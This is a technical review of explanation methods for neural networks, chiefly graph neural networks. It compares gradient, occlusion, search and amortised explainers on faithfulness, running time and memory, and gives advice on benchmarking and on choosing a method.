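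Only the method that Zhang and McMillan deliberately designed to fail clearly does so. Grad-CAM is far faster than RISE and Extremal Perturbation, which optimises one smooth mask at a time, yet all three have similar ratios. Rerouting is therefore a risk when a method optimises a score without limits, but slow methods in general don't appear to have this problem. Zhang and McMillan did not test occlusion or greedy search over image regions. A search that can only switch 50 whole regions on or off probably reroutes less than an optimiser that adjusts every pixel, because it has far fewer ways to exploit a network, but this is an inference.

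The constrained optimiser blocks any update that would push an internal value further from its value on the intact image. The constraint brought $\rho$ back to a level similar to that of the other methods, but removed most of the gain in insertion. The lead over Grad-CAM fell from 0.276 to 0.059 on VGG16 and from 0.286 to 0.027 on ResNet50. Some of that loss may come from a harder optimisation problem.

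The test worked less well on DeiT-Small, a transformer, where Zhang and McMillan removed image patches instead of channels. The unconstrained optimiser had a ratio of 0.453, slightly better than the 0.467 of AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation. The black-picture test still exposed the optimiser, with a rate of 99.5%.

### Averaged scores and hard cuts

Evaluators can also put a method at a disadvantage before they compute any score, when they convert masks to a common form. Averaging node scores to get edge scores is one example. Suppose node A has neighbours B and C, and the decisive evidence is at D, which connects to A only through C. C's own features are all zero. A gradient method might then give these scores (invented numbers):

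| Node | Score | Edge | Average of its two ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | C – D | 0.45 |
| B | 0.20 | A – B | 0.25 |
| C | 0.00 | A – C | 0.15 |
| D | 0.90 | | |

The top two edges are C–D and A–B. Without A–C, no information from D can reach A, so the explanation fails the sufficiency test even though the method correctly identified D. Gradients with respect to edge weights would again have avoided the problem, because that information passes through A–C.

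This conversion probably lowered the gradient methods' scores in GraphFramEx, which attributes their poor results on the eBay graph to it. Nerini and colleagues scored edges and features separately, and Input×Gradient did well on both. But the two benchmarks also used different models and quality scores. No study appears to have tested the same gradient method with and without averaging on the same models, so it is unknown how much the conversion lowers scores.

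Converting a soft mask to a hard one can also change the ranking. When Amara, El-Assady and Ying scored the same explainers with soft and hard masks, the top three differed on five of six datasets. They point out that a hard mask penalises explanations that are in several pieces, because the pieces cannot exchange messages. SubgraphX avoids this by always returning a connected subgraph, while the ten highest-scoring edges in a list may be scattered. Hard masks therefore probably lower the scores of gradient methods more than those of SubgraphX, but this too is an inference. Occlusion also scores edges separately, so it would be penalised in the same way.

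Soft masks can bias a comparison too, so Huang and Chan rescaled them. Hard masks can also lower slow methods' scores. When Zhang and McMillan made their constrained optimiser use hard masks throughout, its insertion score on VGG16 fell from 0.512 to 0.128.

### Judging explanations by generalisation

In February 2026, Zhang, Betala and Agarwal, in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, proposed a test that doesn't remove anything from the input. They reason that features which really cause a label should stay predictive when the data change, so a model that concentrates on them should generalise better. The test has four steps:

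1. Explain a trained model's predictions and keep the top 30% of nodes in each graph.
2. Find the connected pattern that occurs most often in these explanations, and mark every occurrence of it as important.
3. Train a new model with a penalty on its gradients for all other nodes.
4. Test the new model on graphs that differ from its training data, for example in molecular weight.

The score is the percentage change in accuracy compared with a model trained without the penalty. If that model's accuracy on the new graphs is 0.80 and the guided model's is 0.84, the explainer scores 5%.

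Zhang, Betala and Agarwal trained 11,200 models for the experiment. Explanations known to be correct raised the accuracy of graph attention networks by up to 10.6%. On MUTAG, a set of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, most explainers also helped, but by much less. Input×Gradient made the new model worse on two of the four weight ranges.

On synthetic graphs with planted triangles, many explainers scored exactly zero because of how the test builds its masks. The most common pattern was often a plain path of three nodes, which occurs almost everywhere, so every node counted as important and there was nothing to penalise. Only saliency and PGExplainer scored above zero.

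These results don't change the ranking of fast and slow methods. The eight explainers were five gradient methods and three that learn masks (GNNExplainer, GraphMask and PGExplainer), with no occlusion or search methods. The published scores are also biased upward, because each is the best of several results on different test groups.

The test also measures how well an explanation captures the phenomenon being predicted, rather than how well it describes the model. Suppose a model predicts toxicity from a feature that only happens to be common among toxic molecules in the training data. A faithful explainer would identify that feature, the new model would learn to rely on it, and its accuracy would fall on molecules from other sources. The explainer would then get a low score even though it described the original model correctly.

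## Whether reported running times can be compared

Published running times for the same explainer vary widely. GNNExplainer took 16.2 seconds per molecule in the SubgraphX paper, about 7 seconds per node in Duval and Malliaros's tests, 2.44 seconds in one of Nerini and colleagues' tasks, and just under a second per Cora node in Akkas's comparison. The longest time is 17 times the shortest. The four studies used different graphs, settings, code and hardware, so readers can't rank explainers by taking each one's time from a different paper. Times within one paper are safer to compare, but they also depend on choices that have little to do with the methods.

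### Counting passes for an imagined model

Suppose a model has 500 features and takes 2 ms for a forward pass and 4 ms for a backward pass. If the explainers do no other work, their times are:

| Explainer | Forward passes | Backward passes | One input at a time | Batches of up to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1 | 1 | 6 ms | 6 ms |
| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | 50 | 50 | 0.3 s | 0.03 s |
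| Occlusion | 501 | 0 | 1.0 s | 0.10 s |
| Optimised mask, 200 rounds | 200 | 200 | 1.2 s | 1.2 s |
| Search over 1,000 random sets | 1,000 | 0 | 2.0 s | 0.20 s |

The last column assumes that a GPU takes only five times as long to process a batch of 50 inputs as a single input, because a single input leaves most of it idle. With this assumption, occlusion takes 17 times as long as saliency instead of 167 times, and the search, previously the slowest method, becomes six times as fast as the optimised mask. Batching does not speed up the optimised mask, because each round needs the result of the previous one. For the same reason, batching speeds up a random search more than a search that uses the last score to choose each new set.

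Batching narrows the gap between saliency and occlusion only when a user wants a single explanation. With 50 inputs, saliency can explain them all in one 30 ms batch, or 0.6 ms each. Occlusion already fills its batches with altered copies of one input, so it still needs 100 ms per explanation. This makes it about 170 times slower than saliency, close to the ratio without batching.

The code can affect running time even more than batching does. Akkas ran GraphSVX's sampling method inside the GNNShap software, scoring edges instead of nodes. Explaining 100 Cora nodes took 24 seconds with 10,000 samples per node, while the original GraphSVX code took 908 seconds with 1,000, or nearly 380 times as long per sample.

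### A gap of 10,000 on graphs and 10 to 25 on images

Amara and colleagues found occlusion to be 10,000 times slower than saliency, and the size of their graphs probably explains most of this difference. Their ten real datasets range from 295 edges (Cornell, a set of university web pages) to 217,073 (Squirrel), with an average of about 51,000. If occlusion removes each edge once, it needs about 51,000 forward passes on average. Saliency's two passes take as long as three forward passes in the imagined model, so occlusion would take about 17,000 times as long, which is the same order of magnitude as the reported figure.

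The size of the ratio suggests that occlusion was run on the whole graph, though Amara and colleagues allow the computation graph to be either the whole graph or the neighbourhood of the explained node. With neighbourhoods alone, the gap would be much smaller. Akkas counts an average of 159 edges that can affect a prediction on Cora and 858 on the Facebook graph, so occlusion would be only about 50 to 300 times slower than saliency.

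If the inference is right, nearly all of occlusion's passes were wasted on edges too far away to matter. The average also combines very different datasets. The same calculation gives a ratio of about 100 on Cornell and 72,000 on Squirrel, and Squirrel and Facebook together have three quarters of all the edges. The 10,000-fold figure is therefore a poor guide to how long occlusion would take on a small graph, or with code that cuts out the neighbourhood first.

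On images the gap is far smaller. Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, timed standard explainers for comparison with a network they had trained to produce explanations. The times are in milliseconds per image:

| Images | Network | Saliency | Input×Gradient | Occlusion | Occlusion ÷ saliency | Occlusion ÷ Input×Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina scans | DeiT | 3.9 | 3.7 | 96.1 | 25 | 26 |
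| Retina scans | EfficientNet | 6.5 | 2.6 | 67.7 | 10 | 26 |
| Retina scans | ResNet50 | 8.5 | 3.1 | 170.3 | 20 | 54 |
| ImageNet | DeiT | 11.3 | 3.8 | 115.4 | 10 | 30 |
| ImageNet | EfficientNet | 6.5 | 2.0 | 72.4 | 11 | 37 |
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | 9.3 | 3.4 | 185.7 | 20 | 55 |

Occlusion was this fast because Guo and colleagues hid a square 50 pixels wide and moved it 25 pixels at a time. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for these networks, has 64 positions for the square. With the intact image, that makes 65 forward passes, so occlusion's expected running time is about 22 times that of saliency. Hiding each of the 50,176 pixels separately would raise the ratio to nearly 17,000, about the same as the estimate for graphs. The large gap on graphs and the small one on images are therefore consistent, given the different numbers of features.

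The table also shows that such timings can be rough. Input×Gradient needs the same two passes as Saliency plus a multiplication, yet it appears up to three times as fast. With the same type of network, DeiT, Saliency takes almost three times as long for ImageNet pictures as for retina scans. A threefold difference between two explainers in these timings may therefore not reflect a real difference in speed.

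The times also depend on settings that affect quality. Guo and colleagues gave LIME only ten samples per image, far too few to determine separate scores for the 196 patches in each image. LIME still took 121 ms on ImageNet with DeiT, longer than occlusion took with 65 passes, so most of LIME's time probably went on work outside the network. Hase and colleagues gave LIME about 1,000 passes in their text comparison. The ten-sample time is a poor guide to how long a good LIME explanation would take.

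### What a single average leaves out

An average time per explanation equals latency only if the explainer handles one input at a time. In the imagined model, the 50 batched saliency explanations average 0.6 ms each, but every user waits 30 ms. Guo and colleagues use average times per sample to recommend their explainer for stock trading and other uses where latency is critical.

Some of their text timings are hard to explain without batching. For a Transformer that classifies news articles of up to 128 tokens, occlusion takes 38 times as long as saliency, close to the ratio expected from the number of passes. For one that classifies film reviews of up to 200 tokens, it takes only 2.5 times as long. The smaller ratio would make sense if the software tested most of the altered reviews in one large batch, but not the altered news articles.

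Averages also hide slow cases. Akkas reports total times for 100 nodes, and GNNShap takes 46 seconds on the physics co-author graph, or about half a second per node. But the number of edges that can affect a prediction in that graph ranges from 4 to 10,530, so explaining the prediction for a highly connected author could take much longer than the average.

Training time is also easy to overlook. On a co-author graph of computer scientists, PGExplainer takes 0.07 seconds per explanation and GNNShap takes 0.19, but PGExplainer also needs 1,832 seconds of training, which Akkas reports in brackets beside these figures. PGExplainer would have to explain about 14,800 of the graph's 18,333 nodes before it saved any time overall. On Cora, where training takes 22.5 seconds, it would break even after about 360 nodes.

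The published time for a random method normally covers a single run, so a user who follows the advice to run GNNExplainer several times waits several times as long as the published time.

GNNExplainer's time can also depend on how much of the graph the code processes. PyTorch Geometric's version processes the whole graph, so Akkas cut out each node's neighbourhood before running it. Explaining 100 nodes then took between 94 and 98 seconds on each of the six main datasets, although the average number of relevant edges ranged from 25 to 858. At this size, the fixed overhead of starting each round probably takes up most of the time. On the physics graph, the unmodified code would process 495,924 edges to explain a prediction that depends on an average of 429. A benchmark that used the unmodified code could make GNNExplainer seem to scale badly for reasons unrelated to the method.

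Hardware changes the ratios between explainers' running times as well as the times themselves. A GPU with more memory can run larger batches, which speeds up occlusion and sampling but not a single saliency explanation. Akkas had to reduce GNNShap's batches from 1,024 samples to 128 on the physics graph because the 24 GB GPU could not hold more.

If a paper names its hardware and settings, readers can estimate running times for themselves. On one RTX 3090 card, Zhang and McMillan measured 1.58 seconds per image for their constrained insertion optimiser, 6.34 for RISE and 33.5 for Extremal Perturbation. The optimiser runs 100 rounds for each of five masks, so a round takes about 3 ms. A reader with a different card can time one round and multiply by 500 to estimate the total.

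### Memory and code in video explanations

A method can be fast and still need more memory than the user has. In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) measured both the running time and memory use of explainers for VideoMamba, a network that classifies videos by reading image patches in sequence and updating a fixed-size internal state. Their explainer, READ, splits the final state into contributions from each patch and needs no backward pass. They compared it with Integrated Gradients, Layer-CAM (a relative of Grad-CAM) and MambaLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for this kind of network.

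These results are for the small version of VideoMamba. Faithfulness, measured on a dataset of people handling objects, is the average confidence as the most important regions are added minus the average confidence as they are removed.

| Method | Backward passes | Time | Peak memory | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 0 | 21 ms | 0.27 GB | – |
| Layer-CAM | 1 | 125 ms | 3.06 GB | 0.302 |
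| Integrated Gradients, 16 steps | 16 | 994 ms | 2.97 GB | 0.217 |
| MambaLRP, original code | 1 | 14,874 ms | 3.30 GB | 0.474 |
| MambaLRP, rewritten code | 1 | 97 ms | 3.73 GB | 0.474 |
| READ | 0 | 88 ms | 1.98 GB | 0.390 |
| READ, one block at a time | 0 | 116 ms | 0.32 GB | 0.390 |

The two versions of MambaLRP produce practically the same explanations, but one is 153 times as fast. The original code steps through the video's patches in a Python loop, while Trędowicz and colleagues rewrote it to use an optimised GPU routine. A benchmark using only the original code would have shown MambaLRP scoring 0.084 higher than READ in faithfulness but taking 169 times as long. With the rewritten code, MambaLRP achieves the same gain and takes only about 10% longer than READ. Much of an apparent trade-off between speed and quality can therefore come from how a method is programmed.

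The methods compare differently on memory than on running time. A backward pass requires keeping the intermediate values from every layer, and Layer-CAM uses 11 times as much memory as a plain prediction. READ can process one block of layers at a time and discard that block's values before starting the next, which takes 28 ms longer but cuts peak memory from 1.98 to 0.32 GB. The saving grows with the size of the network. On the medium version, the rewritten MambaLRP needs 7.01 GB more than the prediction alone, while block-by-block READ needs 0.06 GB more.

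Trędowicz and colleagues did not test occlusion, but it should need little more memory than a prediction if it runs one altered input at a time. It could then run on a card too small for any of the backward-pass methods in the table. Batching would remove this advantage, because it keeps several altered inputs in memory at once.

Times are easily mixed up, even in this careful study. It gives READ's time on the medium network as 88, 125 and 162 ms in different places. The 88 ms figure is for the small network, 125 ms excludes prediction time, and 162 ms is the total.

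### Slow methods that never get tested

Benchmarks sometimes leave out methods because they are slow. Akkas tried SubgraphX on 15 Cora nodes with fewer than 50 edges each and dropped it after it took more than 6,000 seconds. At that rate, the full set of 100 nodes would have taken at least 11 hours, and probably much longer, because the average node has 159 edges. The decision is understandable, but it means that GNNShap's lead in fidelity is only over methods fast enough to finish the benchmark. It is unknown whether a tree search would have found better explanations for the same nodes.

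A slow method can also be compared using fewer samples than its competitors. In the same study, GraphSVX was limited to 1,000 samples per node because more would have made it even slower, while GNNShap used at least 10,000. This limit may explain part of the difference in their scores.

Memory limits also keep some methods out of comparisons. Trędowicz and colleagues left out an explainer that computes the influence of every position in a video on every other, because it would have needed 1.3 terabytes for 16 frames. In Akkas's study, the explainer OrphicX ran out of memory on both co-author graphs, so it has no scores for them.

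These omissions could hide an advantage of slow methods, but they don't prove that there is one. Amara and colleagues did include SubgraphX, and it was not among the leading methods for explaining node predictions. Longa and colleagues found it the most dependable explainer for whole-graph predictions. Leaving it out therefore matters more in a benchmark of whole-graph predictions than in one of node predictions.

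### What a fair report of time would contain

The measurements by Trędowicz and colleagues are a good example to follow. They used one named GPU, explained one video at a time, and repeated each measurement five times on five videos after a warm-up, since the first run often includes one-off setup work. They also waited for the GPU to finish before stopping the timer. Otherwise the recorded time can be too short, because a program can hand work to the GPU and continue before that work is done. They timed a plain prediction in the same way, so readers can separate the time taken by the explanation from the time taken to run the model.

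A full report would add:

- the number of features and of forward and backward passes, which readers can convert into times for their own model;
- the latency for one input, including the slowest cases, and separately the throughput at a stated batch size;
- training time, with the number of explanations needed to recover it;
- the number of runs behind each explanation, if the method is random;
- peak memory, and whether a graph explainer worked on the whole graph or a neighbourhood;
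- quality scores from the same settings as the times, so that nobody pairs the speed of ten samples with the quality of a thousand;
- for methods too slow to run in full, scores on a small subset next to the fast methods' scores on the same cases. Even 15 Cora nodes would have allowed a first comparison between SubgraphX and GNNShap.

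## Getting a good explanation quickly

In one task of the July 2026 benchmark by Nerini and colleagues, an explanation took 0.02 seconds with Input×Gradient and 2.44 seconds with GNNExplainer. For an analyst asking about a single flagged transaction, the difference is a short pause. A company explaining a million predictions on one machine would need 5.6 hours with Input×Gradient and 28 days with GNNExplainer. With 100 machines, the GNNExplainer job would take under seven hours. Extra machines would not shorten the analyst's wait, because each round of GNNExplainer depends on the result of the previous one.

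Nerini and colleagues suggest limits of 100 to 300 milliseconds per explanation for interactive dashboards, seconds to minutes for batch jobs, and hours for offline audits. They cite no evidence from users for these limits. GNNExplainer exceeds the interactive limit on all four of their task types. The batch limit only suits small batches, since a million explanations at a minute each would take almost two years on one machine.

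### How long people will wait

Amara and colleagues justified measuring speed in 2022 by saying that users "might want rapid answers", but they did not test this. Studies of how people use explanations mostly measure how long people take to act once they have one. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), the explanation appeared word by word, and the timer started only when the last word was on screen, so the response times leave out the wait. The study found that people responded much more slowly to extremely persuasive explanations.

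*Less or More* (2025) tested explanations of AI recommendations on very small devices. People took longer to choose a recommendation when it came with an explanation, and unstructured explanations added about 2.4 times as much time as structured ones. A shorter or better organised mask might therefore save an analyst more time than a faster explainer would.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) found that people weigh the time and effort an explanation takes against its benefit, and value explanations more when the task is hard or the explanation is easy to understand. A delay would presumably add to that time, so people might skip a slow explanation on an easy case and wait for it on a hard one. This is a guess, because direct evidence on whether delay changes how people use explanations is hard to find.

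### PGExplainer and the break-even point

Amortised explainers are the main attempt to avoid the trade-off between speed and quality. They do the slow computation during training, so each explanation then takes about one pass through a network.

PGExplainer, which Luo and colleagues introduced in 2020, is the best-known example for graphs. A small network takes the model's representations of an edge's two nodes and outputs the probability that the edge belongs in the explanation. PGExplainer's training goal is similar to GNNExplainer's, but it learns one rule from many predictions and applies that rule to new predictions, instead of learning a new mask for each one.

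If training takes $T$ seconds, the number of explanations needed to recover that time is

$$n = \frac{T}{t_{\text{slow}} - t_{\text{fast}}}$$

In the SubgraphX paper's timings on molecules, PGExplainer took 362 seconds to train and then 0.02 seconds per molecule, while GNNExplainer took 16.2 seconds per molecule and SubgraphX took 77.8. Including training, PGExplainer takes less total time than GNNExplainer from the 23rd molecule, with slightly lower fidelity (0.18 against 0.19). It takes less total time than SubgraphX from the fifth molecule, but its fidelity is much lower than SubgraphX's 0.55.

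The number of explanations PGExplainer needs to break even depends heavily on the method it is compared with. It needed about 14,800 against GNNShap on a large co-author graph, and it would never break even against a gradient method that also takes 0.02 seconds. The count restarts whenever the company retrains its fraud model, because PGExplainer's rule relies on the old model's representations. Even without retraining, a new kind of fraud could produce representations unlike those in the training set, and PGExplainer would still return a mask with no sign that anything was wrong.

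### DeepFaith

Guo and colleagues trained DeepFaith, their 2025 explainer, on the output of existing explainers. For one image task, they ran 14 methods on 20,000 ImageNet pictures, removed near-duplicate explanations of the same picture, and scored the rest on ten measures of faithfulness. They discarded any explanation that fell below a cutoff on any measure. DeepFaith first learns to imitate the remaining explanations. Training then gradually shifts toward making the scores DeepFaith assigns to any group of features add up to a number that tracks the effect of removing that group.

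On retina scans with the DeiT network, using both stages gave a better deletion score (0.356, where lower is better) than imitation alone (0.463) or the second goal alone (0.830).

DeepFaith had the best average rank across the ten measures on ten of twelve tasks and tied for best on the other two, both of them news classification. On those two it tied with occlusion, among other methods, but ran 51 and 59 times as fast as occlusion. On ImageNet with DeiT, DeepFaith took 3.1 milliseconds per picture and occlusion took 115. Grad-CAM++ took 6.0, so DeepFaith's speed advantage over fast gradient methods is small.

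The quality comparison favours DeepFaith because Guo and colleagues judged it by the same ten measures they used to choose its training data, and because they gave LIME and Kernel SHAP only ten samples each. Average ranks also hide how large the differences between methods are.

DeepFaith's reported running times exclude the cost of training, but they allow a rough lower bound on it. Nine of the methods timed on ImageNet with DeiT take a total of 0.57 seconds per picture, or 3.2 hours for 20,000 pictures. DeepFaith saves 0.11 seconds per picture compared with occlusion, so it would have to explain about 100,000 pictures to recover the 3.2 hours. The true break-even point is higher, because this estimate leaves out the other methods, the scoring and the training itself.

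The main tests used held-out examples from the same datasets, so they give little evidence about performance on unfamiliar inputs. DeepFaith also has an unusual weakness because, after training, it uses only the input and never runs the model it explains. If a company updates the model, DeepFaith's explanations will still describe the old version until someone retrains DeepFaith.

### OperatorSHAP

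Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026), in *OperatorSHAP*, built an amortised explainer for neural operators, which are networks that stand in for slow physics simulations. A neural operator might take the height of the water across a basin and predict the height half a second later. The features are the cells of a grid over the basin, and the explainer scores how much each cell contributed to the prediction at one chosen point. It learns as follows:

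1. Pick an input, a point to explain and a random set $S$ of cells.
2. Keep the cells in $S$, set the others to a baseline (usually zero), and run the model. Let $v(S)$ be the change in its output compared with an input that is all baseline.
3. Run the explainer on the full input and add up its scores $\phi_i$ for the cells in $S$.
4. Adjust the explainer to reduce $\big(v(S) - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i\big)^2$.

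Kernel SHAP fits a sum of feature contributions separately for each input. OperatorSHAP trains one network to produce these contributions for all inputs, without needing Shapley values computed in advance. Its training loss comes from FastSHAP, an earlier explainer that requires every input to have the same grid.

Stiller and colleagues measured how long other methods took to match OperatorSHAP's faithfulness on four problems with 256 cells each:

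| Problem | Kernel SHAP's running time when it matched | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow water | about 950 times OperatorSHAP's | never matched |
| Reaction and diffusion of chemicals | about 3,600 times | never matched |
| Burgers' equation (a simple model of fluid flow) | – | matched in one or two steps |
| Heat in two dimensions | – | matched in one or two steps |

Where Integrated Gradients matched OperatorSHAP, it took only 1.5 to 1.9 times as long and needed no training. Stiller and colleagues explain that gradients work well when the cells contribute almost independently, as they do in most of the problems in their study.

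Even where Integrated Gradients never caught up with OperatorSHAP, the difference could be small. On shallow water with 256 cells, it scored 0.869 with 50 steps, against 0.881 for OperatorSHAP. With 1,024 cells, it was slightly ahead, at 0.980 against 0.974. The score measures how well the explanation predicts $v(S)$ for random sets of cells, which is what OperatorSHAP is trained to do. The factors of 950 and 3,600 come from single runs, so they are rough.

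Training an explainer in advance has a clearer advantage when the model's output is a yes-or-no decision. The gradient of such an output is zero almost everywhere, and Integrated Gradients gave every cell a score of zero. In the shallow-water test with 256 cells, a version of OperatorSHAP trained for yes-or-no decisions had a correlation of 0.978 with a Shapley estimate that needs much more computation. Kernel SHAP reached 0.539 using 1,024 runs of the model.

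OperatorSHAP must produce between 11,000 and 370,000 explanations to save as much computing time as its training took, depending on the problem and the method it replaces. At 1,000 explanations a day, that takes between 11 days and about a year. Stiller and colleagues accept that few people outside industry will need so many explanations before the model changes.

The tests on unfamiliar inputs used grid sizes that the explainer never saw in training. On Burgers' equation, leaving a size out of training did no harm. On the two-dimensional heat equation, the harm was small for a size within the training range and large for a grid finer than any in training. Neither test covers a new kind of flow.

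OperatorSHAP explained some inputs poorly even when they were familiar. On a 64-cell problem where a substance spreads through a material that absorbs it, its median score was 0.947, but a quarter of its scores were 0.28 or lower. The corresponding cutoff for Integrated Gradients was 0.975. A user could catch the worst failures by running the model on a few dozen random sets of cells and comparing the results with the explainer's sums, which would still take far fewer model runs than Kernel SHAP needs.

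### A fast mask with a slow check

Using a gradient method to shortlist features and then running occlusion only on those also saves time. For an average Cora prediction, Input×Gradient followed by occlusion of its top 20 edges takes 21 forward passes and one backward pass, while full occlusion takes 160 forward passes.

Kramár and colleagues showed that this two-step procedure works well for the internal components of language models, but it appears to be untested for edges, words and image patches. It misses important edges whose gradients are close to zero, because they never reach the shortlist. Testing ten random edges from outside the shortlist would take ten more passes and give some idea of how often this happens.

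An even faster check tests the whole mask with two forward passes. Suppose Input×Gradient picks out the three edges that link transaction T to its payment token and the two earlier purchases. One pass without those edges shows whether the flag disappears, and another with only those edges shows whether it remains. If the mask passes both tests, it has the best possible result on the class-change versions of fidelity+ and fidelity− for this transaction, so a slower explainer could not score better, although it might find a smaller mask. Like fidelity, the check can mislead when the reduced graph is out-of-distribution.

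### Stopping a sampler early

Users can stop an explainer that draws random samples at any time, but it is hard to know in advance how many samples are enough. On Cora, GNNShap's fidelity+ did not improve beyond 10,000 samples, so it was sensible to stop there.

*Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) plots running time against agreement with the result from all the rows of data, but for a different kind of explainer. This one ranks features across a whole dataset by how consistently each one moves with the model's output, and saves time by using fewer rows. With 20% to 40% of the rows, it was three to nine times as fast and usually picked nearly the same top eight features. On one dataset, using 20% of the rows cut the time from 18.3 to 4.1 seconds.

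The full ranking was less stable. In a separate test with 10% to 20% of the data, its Kendall correlation with the ranking from all the data was only about 0.5, where 1 means an identical order. Sengupta and colleagues say that retraining the model accounts for most of the running time, so much of the time saved comes from training on less data. Their curves are therefore weak evidence that a sampler explaining a single prediction can stop after a fifth of its samples.

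The Kernel SHAP results from Stiller and colleagues bear more directly on the question. These are the correlations with a much longer run on Burgers' equation:

| Cells | Runs of the model | Runs per cell | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1,024 | 16 | 0.999 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 8 | 0.992 |
| 256 | 1,024 | 4 | 0.946 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 2 | 0.119 |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | 2 | 0.050 |

Halving the samples per cell from 16 to 8 barely reduces the explanation's quality, but halving them from 4 to 2 makes the explanation useless. Kernel SHAP estimates one number per cell, and two samples per cell are barely enough to determine those numbers. A fixed limit of 1,000 samples would therefore work for a small graph but fail badly on a large one.

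A better rule would stop when the uncertainty in the scores is small enough. Nerini and colleagues use such a rule to measure explanation quality. They start checking the standard error after 30 trials and stop once the estimate is precise enough or clearly differs from a threshold. This cut the average number of trials from 100 to between 35 and 40, which makes their benchmark faster but doesn't speed up any explainer. A sampler could use a similar rule and stop once the scores of the tenth and eleventh features are clearly separated, but none of these studies tested that.

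### Explaining many nodes at once

Explaining several nodes of one graph together can mix their gradients, which doesn't happen with separate images. If transactions T and U share a payment token, a backward pass for both adds their gradients at the token, and the two contributions can't be separated from the sum.

Llorente, Boal and colleagues (2026), in *Parallelizing Node-Level Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, speed up explanation by cutting the graph into clusters. They copy back into each cluster the neighbours it lost, so that predictions near the border stay the same. They then explain one node from each cluster at the same time. With 16 clusters, the time saliency took to explain every node fell from 28.4 to 4.3 seconds on Cora and from 401 to 182 seconds on PubMed.

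The copies take up memory and add work. If the graph has $m$ edges and the copying adds $r$ more, $c$ clusters should make the job faster by a factor of about

$$\frac{c}{1 + r/m}$$

For GNNExplainer on Cora with 128 clusters, $r/m$ was 28.6, so the formula predicts a 4.3-fold speedup. The measured time fell from 3,069 to 128 seconds, a 24-fold speedup. Llorente and colleagues attribute the extra gain to running fewer steps in slow Python code. The graph also grew to about 29 times its original number of nodes, and GNNExplainer could not run on PubMed with their hardware.

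This speeds up the whole job but lengthens the wait for a single explanation. Cora has 2,708 nodes, so GNNExplainer originally took about 1.1 seconds per node. With 128 clusters of equal size, the job needs about 22 batches of about six seconds each. The method suits a nightly job but not an analyst waiting for one explanation.

Llorente and colleagues say that copying all the missing neighbours leaves the explanations exactly the same as before, but their GNNExplainer results don't quite show this. With eight clusters and full copying, 72% of the explanations had at least one node whose score moved by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. GNNExplainer's random starting values probably caused most of these changes, but confirming that would take a repeat run without clusters. Skipping the copying cut the time with 128 clusters to 25 seconds, but 71% of the explanations then had at least one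 node whose score moved by more than 0.7, which is too large a change for most uses.

### Recommendations from 2022 and 2026

Amara and colleagues turned their results into a decision tree for choosing an explainer. The tree branches on whether the user wants to explain the model or the phenomenon, whether the mask should be soft or hard, and whether the prediction is correct. It then lists the best methods for explanations that are necessary, sufficient, or both. Only five methods appear in the tree: saliency, occlusion, Grad-CAM, PGM-Explainer and PageRank.

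The tree was a useful early attempt because it made users decide what kind of explanation they needed. But it is hard to follow in practice, because an analyst looking at a new flag doesn't yet know whether the prediction is correct. The tree also leaves out running time, so it can lead a user to occlusion, which took 10,000 times as long as saliency in the same study. It omits GNNExplainer, by far the best method on the eBay graph. PageRank is an odd choice for explaining a model because it ignores the model, even if its masks often preserve the prediction.

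Nerini and colleagues gave simpler advice in July 2026. They recommend Input×Gradient as the default for tasks about nodes and edges, and Integrated Gradients only when time doesn't matter. They suggest deconvolution and guided backpropagation as alternatives when the user mainly cares about edges, and advise against GraphMask.

They also recommend testing the chosen explainer on 50 to 100 of the user's own cases, and on at least 200 before putting it into production. Running times and stability should carry over from a benchmark to new data, but explanation quality may not. They suggest a pertinence of at least 0.6, accepting 0.5 to 0.6 only on difficult tasks and rejecting anything below 0.5, which is roughly the score of a random order. They advise repeating the test whenever the model or the data change.

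This is the better starting point for someone who needs quick answers, mainly because of the advice to test locally. The default is based on a benchmark that included neither occlusion nor any search method. Some of the thresholds are also inconsistent. Nerini and colleagues warn that GNNExplainer's stability of 0.96 to 0.97 may be a problem for regulatory compliance, yet they describe 0.95 or higher as suitable for regulatory reporting.

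### When a slow check is worth its cost

A fast mask is enough when its user can easily check what it highlights. An analyst who sees the payment token highlighted can look up the token's history, and a poor mask wastes a minute or two. A fast mask is also enough for sorting large numbers of cases, and for shallow models where slower methods added little in a local test.

A slower method is worth running in these cases:

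- The mask fails the two-pass check. If the flag remains after the highlighted edges are gone, other edges may carry the same evidence, and a search for a necessary set can look for them.
- The output is a hard yes or no, or has levelled off, so the gradients are close to zero.
- The label describes a whole graph, such as a molecule, where SubgraphX has done well.
- Someone will act on the explanation without being able to check it, for example when a lender has to state its reasons for refusing credit.

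Restricting the slow method to such cases keeps the total time manageable. Explaining a million transactions with Input×Gradient takes 5.6 hours at 0.02 seconds each. The two-pass check adds at most another 5.6 hours, since two forward passes take no longer than the explanation. If 1% of the transactions then need GNNExplainer at 2.44 seconds each, they add 6.8 hours. SubgraphX takes 77.8 seconds per transaction, so the same 10,000 would take nine days, and a company with one machine could use it on only about 1,000 cases a day.
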